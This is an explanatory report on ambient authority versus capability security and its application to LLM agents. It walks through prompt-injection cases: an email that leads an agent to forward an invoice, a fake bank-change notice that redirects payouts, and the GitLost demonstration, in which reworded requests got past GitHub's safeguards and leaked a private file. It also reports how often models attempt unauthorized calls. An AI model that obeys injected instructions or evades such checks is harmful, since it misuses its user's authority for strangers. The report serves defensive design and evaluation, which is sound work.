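# Ambient authority versus capability-based security for tool-using agents

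## What is the difference between ambient authority and a capability?

Access control determines which programs may do what to which files, devices and network connections. Ambient authority and capability-based security have been competing approaches to it since the 1960s. Under ambient authority, a program acts on an object just by naming it, and the system allows the action if the account or role the program runs under has permission. Under capability-based security, a program can act on an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and permits specific operations on it. Mainstream operating systems rely mostly on ambient authority.

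The old debate has come back because of agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending a message or changing a file. An agent often holds much of its user's authority while it reads emails and web pages that strangers wrote. The terms used to discuss this come from work on operating systems, where "capability" has the narrow meaning just given, so this report uses "ability" for what a model can do.

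### Hardy's compiler

The central problem, known as the confused deputy, got its name from a case in about 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy calls his account of it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) "nearly true", with some inessential details changed. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run, was in a directory named SYSX. Customers could run it and give it the name of a file to receive debugging output.

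Hardy and his colleagues had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file named STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL.

A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

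Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file name in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another one appeared.

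The code for debugging output was also correct when it was written. It became wrong when the compiler got its licence, and noticing this would have meant checking every place where the compiler wrote a file. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file kept growing, and they took fourteen boolean operators the last time Hardy wrote them down. Each new clause that allowed some kind of access opened security holes in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked.

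He attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority and no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Its authority over the customer's files came from the customer, and its authority over SYSX came from the licence. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, wrongly uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Tymshare first added a "switch hats" system call, which let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. When it chose the customer's, a request for BILL failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and there was no obvious way to extend the call to kinds of authority other than file access.

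Capabilities remove the fault without any inspection of names. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability to the statistics file, and the customer who runs it supplies another for the debugging output. The compiler writes each kind of output through the capability supplied for it. A customer without access to BILL has no capability to it to supply, and typing the file's name achieves nothing because the compiler never turns a name into a file. Lecture slides with the same title as Hardy's article, *The Confused Deputy*, show how to get this result on an ordinary Unix system. A small launcher program opens the debug file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. The compiler cannot gain access to another file by guessing a different number.

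Retellings often simplify the story by making writing bills part of the compiler's job. Miller, Yee and Shapiro acknowledge doing this in a footnote to *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) and say that the point is the same. They are right about the confusion, but the two versions give the compiler different amounts of authority. In Hardy's version, the licence was too broad because the compiler needed only one file in SYSX but could write to all of them. A licence for STAT alone would have saved the billing records, but a customer could still have named STAT and wiped out the statistics, a danger Hardy also mentions. In the simplified version, the compiler has exactly the authority its job requires and the attack still works, so reducing a program's authority limits the damage but doesn't remove the confusion.

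A token that carries both the choice of file and the right to write to it removes the confusion. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) begins its introduction to the subject with Hardy's motto, "don't separate designation from authority". When the name of an object comes from one party and the permission to use it comes from another, nothing guarantees that the two belong together.

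### Ambient authority and access-control lists

The standard example of ambient authority is a program opening a file. On a Unix system, the program calls `open()` with the file's name and the kind of access it needs, such as reading, but presents no credential. The operating system decides whether to allow the call by checking the file's permissions against the account the program runs under. Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises but does not select. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone who qualifies.

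*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two Unix commands for copying a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell, the program that reads the user's commands, passes `cp` two strings of text. To turn those strings into files, `cp` has to be able to open anything the user might name, so it needs all of the user's authority over the file system. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files itself and passes `cat` two file descriptors. Those are all `cat` needs to copy the file, although on today's systems it still runs with all of the user's authority.

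The usual record behind ambient authority is the access-control list, a list attached to each object of the accounts that may use it and how. The easiest way to compare lists with capabilities is the access matrix, a table that Butler Lampson described in 1971, with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Miller and colleagues give a small one:

| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
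|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

A system of access-control lists stores this table by columns, so it records next to `/etc/motd` that Bob and Carol may read that file. A capability system stores the table by rows, so Bob holds one token for reading `/etc/passwd` and another for reading `/etc/motd`. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call these designs "list-oriented" and "ticket-oriented".

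Capabilities need not make more work for the user. Habitat Chronicles gives the example of opening a document in Microsoft Word. When the user picks a file in the dialog box, the operating system gives Word the file's path name as text, which Word then uses to open the file. Nothing stops Word from using a different path. If the dialog box returned the open file instead, Word could damage that one document but could not reach the network or the user's other files. The user would click the same icon as before, and that click would grant the access. The more familiar remedy, a box that asks for permission at every access, has worked poorly because people soon learn to answer yes without reading.

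### How a program comes to hold a capability

In most capability systems that anyone has built, a capability is a reference to an object in the programmer's sense: a bundle of data and code that other objects can use only by sending it messages. This is the object-capability model. A capability to a file is then a reference to something that accepts messages such as "read" and "write". Programs can affect each other and the outside world only through the references they hold, and there are four ways to come to hold one:

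- Initial conditions. The program already has the reference when the system starts.
- Parenthood. A program that creates a new object receives the only reference to it.
- Endowment. A program that creates another can equip it from the start with some of its own references.
- Introduction. A program that holds references to two others can send one of them a message containing a reference to the other.

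Habitat Chronicles lists three ways to acquire a capability, because it treats the starting state as a kind of endowment. Authority spreads through a running system by introduction, which is the ordinary form of delegation: one program passes some of its authority to another. To let a spelling checker use a document, a text editor must hold references to both the document and the checker. Under the rule Miller and Shapiro state as "only connectivity begets connectivity", two groups of programs can never exchange messages if no chain of references joins them.

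Capabilities are secure only if the underlying system stops programs from forging references or communicating without them. File names don't work as capabilities because anyone can type one. C++ can't enforce capabilities because a program can convert any integer into a pointer to a place in memory. Ordinary Java forbids that conversion, but it lets objects communicate through shared variables they can reach without being given a reference, so Miller and Shapiro exclude it as well.

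They also distinguish permission from authority, which most writing on security treats as synonyms. Permission is the direct right to use an object, while authority covers all the effects a program can cause, including effects through other programs. If a mail program may read a file and forwards copies of it to a calendar program, the calendar program has authority to read the file but not permission. A program with few permissions can therefore have a lot of authority. A program with broad permissions can also give its user little authority. The Unix command for changing a password has permission to rewrite or delete the whole password file, but the person who runs it gains only the authority to change one entry, because that is all the command's code will do.

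### Attenuation and revocation

Attenuation means making a weaker capability from a stronger one by putting another object in between. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) sets out this method at length. The editor gives the spelling checker a reference to an intermediary instead of a direct reference to the document. The intermediary forwards some messages to the document and drops the rest. An intermediary that forwards only "read" is a read-only capability. Any programmer can write one without special privileges or changes to the operating system.

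Intermediaries can also be layered, each narrowing access further. A programmer can use a capability for an entire file system to make one for a single file, then use that to make a read-only one. A capability to the network can likewise be narrowed to a few particular domains. Habitat Chronicles also describes capabilities that work only once, until a certain date, or a limited number of times an hour, conditions that a conventional access-control list cannot express. The holder cannot undo these restrictions. A read-only capability, for example, gives its holder no reference to the underlying document through which to regain write access.

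Revocation, the withdrawal of access already given, uses the same device. Miller and colleagues describe a linked pair of objects, a forwarder and a control. The editor sends the checker the forwarder and keeps the control. Messages pass through the pair to the document until the editor signals the control to drop its reference to the document. The checker still holds its capability but can no longer use it to reach the document. If the checker had passed the capability on to a translation program, that program loses access at the same moment, because it too has only the forwarder.

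### Three claims about capability systems

*Capability Myths Demolished* argues against three beliefs that it describes as common wisdom: that access-control lists and capabilities are equivalent, that a capability system cannot confine authority, and that nobody can revoke access given by a capability.

Miller and colleagues argue that it matters whether a system stores permissions with objects or with programs. An access-control list is stored with the object and points to accounts, so a program that uses the object must get the object's name from somewhere else, separately from the permission. A capability points from the program to the object and can both name the object and grant permission to use it. The two approaches are thought to be equivalent because the rows and columns of an access matrix contain the same entries. Miller and colleagues reply that the matrix is a snapshot with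 no rules for how its entries change.

They add that an access control list has to name its subjects. Programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep such lists current, so these systems group programs under user accounts, whereas a capability system treats each running program as a separate holder. Someone allowed to edit an object's list can also generally change every entry in it, while the holder of a capability manages only what it holds.

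The separation of name from permission is the weightier point because it is inherent in access-control lists, and engineering cannot remove it. The coarse accounts reflect the particular systems the authors knew. The authors acknowledge that Lampson's original scheme allowed much finer-grained subjects, and phone operating systems have since given each app its own identity, though not each run of an app.

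Confinement means letting a program use information while ensuring that the program cannot pass it on. W. E. Boebert argued in 1984 that an unmodified capability system could not do this. His example has two levels of secrecy. A program at the low level holds a capability to write to a low-level segment of memory, and it stores that capability in the segment as if it were data. A program at the high level may read low-level memory, so it can obtain the capability. It then reads a secret and writes it into the low-level segment, where anyone at the low level can read it.

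The attack works only if a program can put a capability anywhere it can put data. Nearly all capability systems prevent this. Their core software treats reading data and reading capabilities as different operations, so a designer can let data pass between levels but block capabilities. The high-level program can then read low-level data without gaining the ability to write there. Miller and colleagues cite a formal verification from 2000 in support. They concede that Boebert's result holds for any system that cannot distinguish transferring a capability from transferring data, such as one whose capabilities are plain strings of bits. This exception has become more important because many of the access tokens that web services issue today are such strings, and anyone who can copy one can use the right it grants.

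On revocation, the paper concedes that once a program holds a capability, nobody else can take it away. But the forwarder can make the capability useless, a technique D. D. Redell described in 1974. The forwarder has to be set up in advance. Someone who hands over a direct reference cannot withdraw it later, whereas an administrator with an access-control list can delete an entry at any time.

Much of the disagreement is about what "capability" means. Many people picture a capability as a key that its holder can copy and give to anyone, and Miller and colleagues agree that such capabilities can't be confined or revoked. Both claims are false for object capabilities, because a program must already hold a reference to another program before it can pass anything to it, and because an intermediary can stand in for the object. Miller and colleagues call the object version the true one because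 all the major capability systems they knew of worked that way. A reader who distrusts arguments from definition can say instead that the two claims are true of some designs and false of others, and can check which kind any new "capability" is.

The paper also notes that capabilities don't prevent confused deputies by themselves. They let a programmer write a deputy that keeps the authority for each purpose separate, but the programmer still has to write it that way. A program that holds many capabilities and tries each in turn until one works has discarded the information about which capability was for which purpose, and is about as exposed as Hardy's compiler.

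### Least privilege and complete mediation

Both kinds of system serve goals that Saltzer and Schroeder set out among eight design principles for protection. One is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the authority its present task needs. They argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. They compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule.

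Miller uses the card game Solitaire to show how far ordinary systems are from giving each program only the authority it needs. Solitaire needs some processor time and memory, a window to draw in and the player's clicks, but it runs with all the player's authority. Miller and Shapiro observe that it could search the player's email for secrets to sell without breaking any rule of the operating system. The `cp` example shows why even a conscientious administrator struggles to limit a program's authority under ambient authority. A program that must open any file by name needs access to every file that somebody might name, so the minimum authority it needs is close to the maximum. Passing it files that are already open reduces that minimum.

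Complete mediation is the rule that a system must check every access to every object. It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a dependable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An object-capability system meets the rule by making references the only way to reach an object, so that holding a reference takes the place of a separate check.

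Mediation alone would not have helped Tymshare, because the operating system did check the request that caused the damage. It verified the compiler's licence and opened the file, but it had no information about whose purpose the write served.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open files or send mail by itself. An agent consists of a model and software that calls the model in a loop. The software sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, which are functions that do things like search an inbox or send a message. The model responds with either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the software to run a named function with given arguments. The software runs the function, adds the result to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats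 until the model produces a final answer. In a simple agent, the functions run with credentials that the user supplied at the start, often for an entire mailbox or drive.

The model receives the user's request and tool results as one sequence of text. Markers distinguish the parts, and developers train models to prioritize the user's words, but nothing in the mechanism forces a model to treat a passage as information rather than an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content that an agent will read, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user.

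Suppose a user asks an agent to read the morning's mail and add any new meetings to the calendar. One message, from a stranger, confirms a meeting on Thursday at three. It also contains an instruction for the assistant managing the mailbox to find the latest invoice and forward it to the sender for verification. The mail-reading tool returns the whole message, and the software adds it to the model's input. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, it produces a tool call to find the invoice, then another to send it to the stranger. The software passes the send request to the mail server with the user's credentials. The server confirms that the account may send mail and sends the invoice.

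## Why is a tool-using agent open to the confused-deputy problem?

The mail server that sent the invoice, like Tymshare's operating system, checked the account's permission but had no information about who wanted the action. Agents are open to this misuse because they usually run with more authority than their task needs, and because the model that decides how to use that authority reads the user's instructions and strangers' text together.

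### Where an agent's authority comes from

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe two routes by which authority reaches an agent. Either the user delegates it and the agent acts in the user's name, or an organization issues it to an identity that belongs to the agent. In ordinary deployments, it mostly takes forms that people and conventional programs were already using:

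- The user's session. An agent working in the user's browser can act on any site where the user has logged in.
- A service account. This is an account for a program instead of a person, and several programs may share it.
- An API key. A program sends this string of characters with each request to a web service, and the key often works until someone cancels it.
- An OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets a user allow one application to act on an account held elsewhere without giving it the password. The token carries "scopes", which are broad permissions such as sending mail.

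Coding agents often pick up whatever credentials are on the developer's machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) gives login keys for remote servers, GitHub access tokens and cloud profiles as examples, and notes that anyone who copies one can generally use it from any machine. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

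Teams often give agents broad access as a shortcut. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a column by an executive at the identity-management company JumpCloud, describes a team that tries out an agent with an existing service account or API key. The trial becomes a production system, and the old credential stays active. JumpCloud sells products that address this problem, but the column's description is consistent with Ganesan's figures.

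Parkinson and colleagues show how large the excess authority can be. Suppose a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in collections called repositories, using an older kind of access token with full repository scope. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools there. A narrower token would suit that task, but the user's next request might be to fix some code or work in another repository. Like `cp`, the assistant has authority for every request it might receive because it has to be ready for any of them.

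### One context for two sources of authority

A programmer could fix Hardy's compiler by writing code that kept the tokens for its two authorities apart. A simple agent has no such code. Its model chooses each tool and its arguments based on text that mixes the user's request with the stranger's email. Replacing the agent's password with a set of capabilities would limit what the agent could reach, but the stranger's text could still influence which capabilities the model used and what it sent through them.

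In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the typed text to the database separately from the command, so that the database can never treat the text as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it.

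David C concludes that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker may get direct use of any tool the model can call, and to rely on safeguards that don't involve a model. He judges that the problem may never go away, but he doesn't prove it. His claim also covers only the model, which leaves open whether the software around it can separate the user's instructions from a stranger's text.

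The party who lacks authority is sometimes the agent's own user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused-deputy attack as one in which (*agent*, *target*) is in *R*, the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, but (*user*, *target*) is not. For example, an employee who is not allowed to see the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own administrative access.

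Running the agent with only that employee's permissions would prevent the salary leak, but it would not help the user whose invoice went to a stranger, because that user was allowed to send the invoice. The stranger lacked authority, but the mail server's check did not cover the stranger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the record of who gave authority to whom from the record of where information came from. An ordinary permission check uses only the first. A mailbox belongs in both, since an agent needs permission to use it and also takes in text from anyone who writes to it.

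### Tool exposure and per-call authorization

Suppose an online shop has a support agent with a tool called `update_payout_account`, which sets the bank account that receives the shop's earnings. The agent reads a support ticket containing a false notice that the shop has changed banks, and the model calls the tool with the attacker's account number. The surrounding software checks that the tool is on the agent's list of tools and that the arguments match the tool's schema, which specifies each argument's type. The account number is a correctly formed string, so the call passes and the shop's earnings go to the attacker.

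Tool exposure determines which tools an agent can see, while per-call authorization determines whether a particular call, with its actual arguments, is allowed. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that software for building agents often provides tool exposure but leaves out per-call authorization. The title uses "capability" loosely to mean access to a tool. If the software runs any well-formed call to a listed tool, the model's request in effect also serves as permission.

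OAuth scopes don't solve the confused-deputy problem. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a kind of operation, not the particular values a user's task calls for. A scope for changing payout details lets an agent direct payouts to either the shop's account or an attacker's.

### An audit of three frameworks

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three widely used agent toolkits: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a default check that compares the argument values in a model's tool call against a policy before the call runs. The check had to use fixed rules rather than a model's judgment, and it had to refuse the call if anything went wrong. None of the three had such a check by default.

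LangChain looks up the tool the model named and runs it with the model's arguments. LangGraph does much the same. Both usually check that the arguments have the right form, but neither checks their values against a policy. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these can't reliably block it. Developers can also add a step for human approval, which is off by default.

LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with whatever arguments the model supplied. If the tool does not exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and does not record a security event. A person can approve a call only if the tool's author has written an approval step.

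With Stripe's toolkit, the developer chooses which actions the agent may take, and the Stripe key can be restricted to certain kinds of operation. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on the model's choice of amount, currency, customer and other payment details. Stripe also runs a remote service for agents, which may make further checks, but Mellafe Zuvic could not inspect its internal code.

To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built a payout tool in LangChain and connected it to a simulated shop. A fixed tool call naming an attacker's account stood in for the output of a model that had followed an injected instruction. LangChain's default software ran the call and changed the payout account. A companion test in LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the call was written in advance, these tests show how the frameworks handle a bad call but don't measure how often models produce one.

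A general-purpose framework cannot know which bank accounts belong to a particular shop, so someone at the shop has to supply that list. The audit found that the default software has no required place to put it, so a developer who never thinks about the question ends up with an agent that accepts any account. The audit reports no software flaw of the kind that vendors patch.

### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote a control called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. It applies five rules to each call:

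1. Scope: the policy must list the tool.
2. Authorization: where the policy restricts an argument, such as an account or a web address, the value must be on the approved list.
3. Money ceiling: a payment or refund must be an ordinary number between zero and a set maximum.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the call must come with a key from a trusted source that identifies the request. This limits the damage from a call that an agent repeats.
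5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

When Mellafe Zuvic sent the same payout call through ScopeGate, the call failed the authorization check because the attacker's account was not on the shop's list of approved accounts. The model's output must never influence that list, even indirectly, because an injection could then make the model add the attacker's account and pay it.

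With ScopeGate, the model still names an account in text and a separate policy determines whether the name is accepted, so the agent does not become a capability system. Hardy rejected programming his compiler to refuse certain file names because nobody could list all the sensitive files. A list of approved names avoids this problem because unknown names fail automatically, but someone has to keep the list up to date.

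Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attempts to get past it, including look-alike letters, invisible characters, values of the wrong type and unusual amounts of money. None succeeded against the final version. The tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier prototype, which accepted as a payment amount "not a number", a value that computers use for undefined results.

In another test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized calls. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were legitimate calls that went through.

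ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate check for mistaken refusals. Ten calls are too few to show much about everyday use, because a control that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time.

The rules can also allow harmful calls that stay within their limits. *Beyond OAuth* gives the example of a $500 payment limit when the user has told the agent to pay $100. A call for $499 breaks the user's instruction but is under the limit, and ScopeGate's ceiling would allow it if the payee was on the approved list.

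### How often models make the unauthorized call

Missing checks matter less if models rarely produce bad calls. In a separate comparison of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic measured how often each attempted an unauthorized action when an injection presented that action as necessary to the user's task. The attempt rate averaged 0.603 for 12 cheaper models that companies might use for high-volume work, and 0.189 for 15 flagship models.

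The rates behind the averages varied widely by model and by the wording of the attack. The cheap model gpt-4o-mini made the attempt every time, and the flagship gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did, but some other flagships had high rates. The small model gemma-3-12b-it never complied with a crude demand for the action, but it complied 57% of the time when the demand looked like part of its task. A developer who tries only crude attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

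These rates count attempts in a test environment, where payments were simulated and no real secrets were at risk, so they don't measure successful theft. One independent researcher wrote the attacks, the audit and the control. Others can easily check the audit because the frameworks' source code is public, but the attack rates depend more heavily on the researcher's choice of test cases.

### The GitHub Agentic Workflows leak

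A 2026 demonstration showed how an agent on a major commercial service could misuse broad access. GitHub Agentic Workflows let a team write plain-language instructions for an agent that responds to events in a repository, such as the assignment of an issue. An issue is a report or request, and in a public repository a stranger can usually post one.

Levi's *GitLost*, published by the security company Noma on 6 July 2026, describes a workflow that read each assigned issue and replied with a comment. It also had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards intended to stop this, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings. The researchers used their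 own test repositories, so no customer lost data.

The workflow did not have that access by default. According to GitHub's documentation, an agent can normally read the repository it runs in and public repositories, but needs an additional credential to read other private ones. Once someone adds that credential, the agent can read every repository it covers unless the team sets a narrower limit. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that the flaw cannot be fixed in code. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow the injected request, but a workflow confined to its own repository could not have leaked a private file from another one.

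A per-call check could also have stopped the leak if its policy had ruled out reading the private repository. But some workflows have good reason to read private repositories, and then both the read and the comment on the issue are permitted calls with permitted arguments. A check that looks at each call separately can miss the harm, which comes from posting in public after reading something private. Parkinson and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on a GitHub-connected agent that worked in much the same way, and they attribute the danger to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a means of sending information out.

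## How can authority be granted to an agent one call at a time?

A credential issued at the start of a session is set before the agent's calls are known, so Surapani and colleagues argue that software should decide on authority at each tool call. ScopeGate does this by approving or denying each call. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that also issues a signed token for each approved call, which the tool's side checks before anything runs.

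AgentCap has three parts outside the model. A wrapper receives the model's tool calls, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token, and a gateway in front of the tools checks the token.

### One payment through AgentCap

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay $98 to account 4471 for electricity. The agent checks the balance and reads the recent transactions. The model then proposes a call to the `send_money` tool, with the account number and the amount as arguments. It must also declare an intent from a fixed list that AgentCap adds to the tool's description, in this case `pay_bill`.

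The wrapper passes the proposal to the policy engine, which applies rules that a developer wrote beforehand. It issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent, which would mean cutting off its authority because of earlier suspicious behavior.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalog. The entry for `send_money` permits writing to a resource named `bank_account/transfers`.
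3. Protected arguments come from an acceptable source. The policy protects the recipient, and account 4471 appears in the user's request.
4. The policy permits the declared intent. For `send_money`, it accepts `pay_bill` and `send_payment`.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough, which for this tool means at least 0.8.
6. The agent already holds a valid token for every prerequisite. A payment requires one for `get_balance`.
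7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds in the same session. A policy can use this rule to keep an agent from both reading sensitive data and sending messages outside.

The token lists the agent, session, action, resource and declared intent, and points to the audit record of the decision. It expires after 30 seconds and allows only one call. The policy engine signs the token with a private key, so any later change makes the signature invalid.

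The agent presents the token with its call. The gateway checks the signature and confirms that the token has not expired, been revoked or used up its budget. It also confirms that the token covers the requested action and resource, and that the agent presenting it is the one named in it, so a thief could not use a copied token from another agent. If every check passes, the gateway forwards the payment to the bank's server. Issuing a token takes a median of about 67 microseconds, and verifying one takes about 80. AgentCap also lets an agent pass a weaker version of its token to another agent.

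The trust score in the fifth condition starts at 0.8 by default and changes as the agent works. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, while each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7. Refused calls count as anomalies, so three refusals in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.274, below the 0.3 threshold at which AgentCap sandboxes the agent.

A single refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8, the score required to make a payment. An attacker who cannot steal money might still disable the agent by getting it to make calls that AgentCap refuses. Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings of the trust rules, and none blocked a legitimate request, but each trial included only one such request.

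### Why the source of an argument matters

Now suppose an attacker has put a note in one of the recent transactions, telling the assistant to send the payment to account 9902. The model follows it and proposes `send_money` with the new account number. The user did ask for a payment, so the action is allowed. The agent has checked the balance, and the model can still declare `pay_bill`. Even a token that expires in 30 seconds and works only once lets the attacker steal the money.

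Suresh and Gao tested this weakness in a small scenario with three malicious calls. All three went through under ambient authority. A comparison system, which limited only token lifetime and the number of calls, allowed eight calls before its budget ran out. AgentCap blocked the three malicious calls and completed the legitimate work.

The third condition catches the change of account. The developer marks the user's request and certain fields controlled by the application as trusted, and marks free text returned by tools as untrusted. AgentCap records which sources each value came from, and refuses a protected argument if its value is supported only by untrusted content. Account 9902 appears only in the transaction note, so AgentCap refuses the payment without needing to recognize the note as an attack. Account 4471 would pass even if the note mentioned it, because the user's request also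 contains it.

This works well when the user names the recipient, but people often ask an assistant to pay a bill and leave it to find the account number in the document. The policy must then either accept the number from the bill, which lets whoever wrote the bill choose the recipient, or block a payment the user wanted. It can avoid that choice only if the same account appears somewhere trusted, such as a saved list of payees. The published rule also checks only the recipient, so a note that led the model to pay the electricity company $980 would pass.

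Other systems check arguments in similar ways. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) sorts each argument by whether it is supported by the user, the record of earlier authorized calls, a safe default value or nothing. *ToolFence* (2026) gives a second language model the proposed call, along with labels showing where its arguments came from, and tells that model to refuse when unsure. A model can handle cases that no developer wrote a rule for, but the decision again depends on a model's judgment.

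### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks. One of them, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. An agent gets a task, such as booking a hotel, that requires a series of tool calls. In the attacked cases, the benchmark places an injection in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Fixed code then checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

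AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 attacked cases, and the version Suresh and Gao used has the same number of tasks but 949 attacked cases. According to *SecOPD* (2026), which used a neighboring version that also has 949 cases, 560 are in the workspace setting. Dividing by the 40 user tasks there gives 14 attacker goals, and the same calculation for each setting gives a total of 35. The 949 cases therefore reuse 35 attacker goals across different user tasks.

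AgentDojo tested a defense in which the model chose the tools it would need before it read any untrusted content. Restricting tools in this way reduced attack success to 7.5%. But in 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so only a check on the arguments can help in those cases.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) takes a simpler approach, combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each request requires the agent to fetch content that a stranger could have written, such as a review of a dentist. Thirty of the instructions tell the agent to do direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door, and 32 tell it to steal data. Each test assumes that the agent has already made the right first call, gives it the poisoned response and checks what it does next. A data-stealing attack succeeds only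 if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker.

### What AgentCap achieved

Suresh and Gao ran each benchmark with and without AgentCap, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4. Clean utility in the table is the share of tasks completed when there is no attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without → with AgentCap | Fall in clean utility |
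|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

Attack success falls sharply, but the loss in completed tasks is harder to judge because it is measured on few tasks. On AgentDojo, the drops of 3.1 and 7.2 points are three and seven of the 97 tasks. InjecAgent has no cases without attacks, so Suresh and Gao made 51 from its user requests. AgentCap completed about six fewer of these with GPT-4o and three fewer with GPT-5.4. They ran each condition once, so a repeat could change these small differences. Random variation is much less likely to explain the drop in attack success from 45.63% to 5.09%.

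AgentDojo also limits the utility that any defense, including AgentCap, can reach under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the benchmark sometimes replaces information the agent needs with the injection. In one case, the injection replaces the contents of the bill the user wants to pay, so the agent could not complete the task under any defense.

The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o were of three kinds:

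- The attacker wanted the agent to write something, not to call a tool. A hotel listing might get the agent to recommend that hotel, for example, and a check on tool calls never examines the answer.
- The attacker chose an argument that the policy did not protect.
- The policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted.

Suresh and Gao describe the last two as gaps in the policy, not failures of enforcement. That describes the software fairly, but the user loses the money either way. Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy before the tests began and didn't change it, so the gaps that let attacks through with GPT-4o were presumably still there when GPT-5.4 was tested. GPT-5.4 must have avoided the calls that would have exploited them, so the model deserves some of the credit for its perfect score.

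The authors wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's list of user tasks. They included no rules aimed at particular attack texts and never adjusted a policy after seeing results. But they knew every kind of request the agent would receive. A bank's developers would have to write rules for requests they had not seen, so their policies would probably refuse more legitimate calls or leave more gaps.

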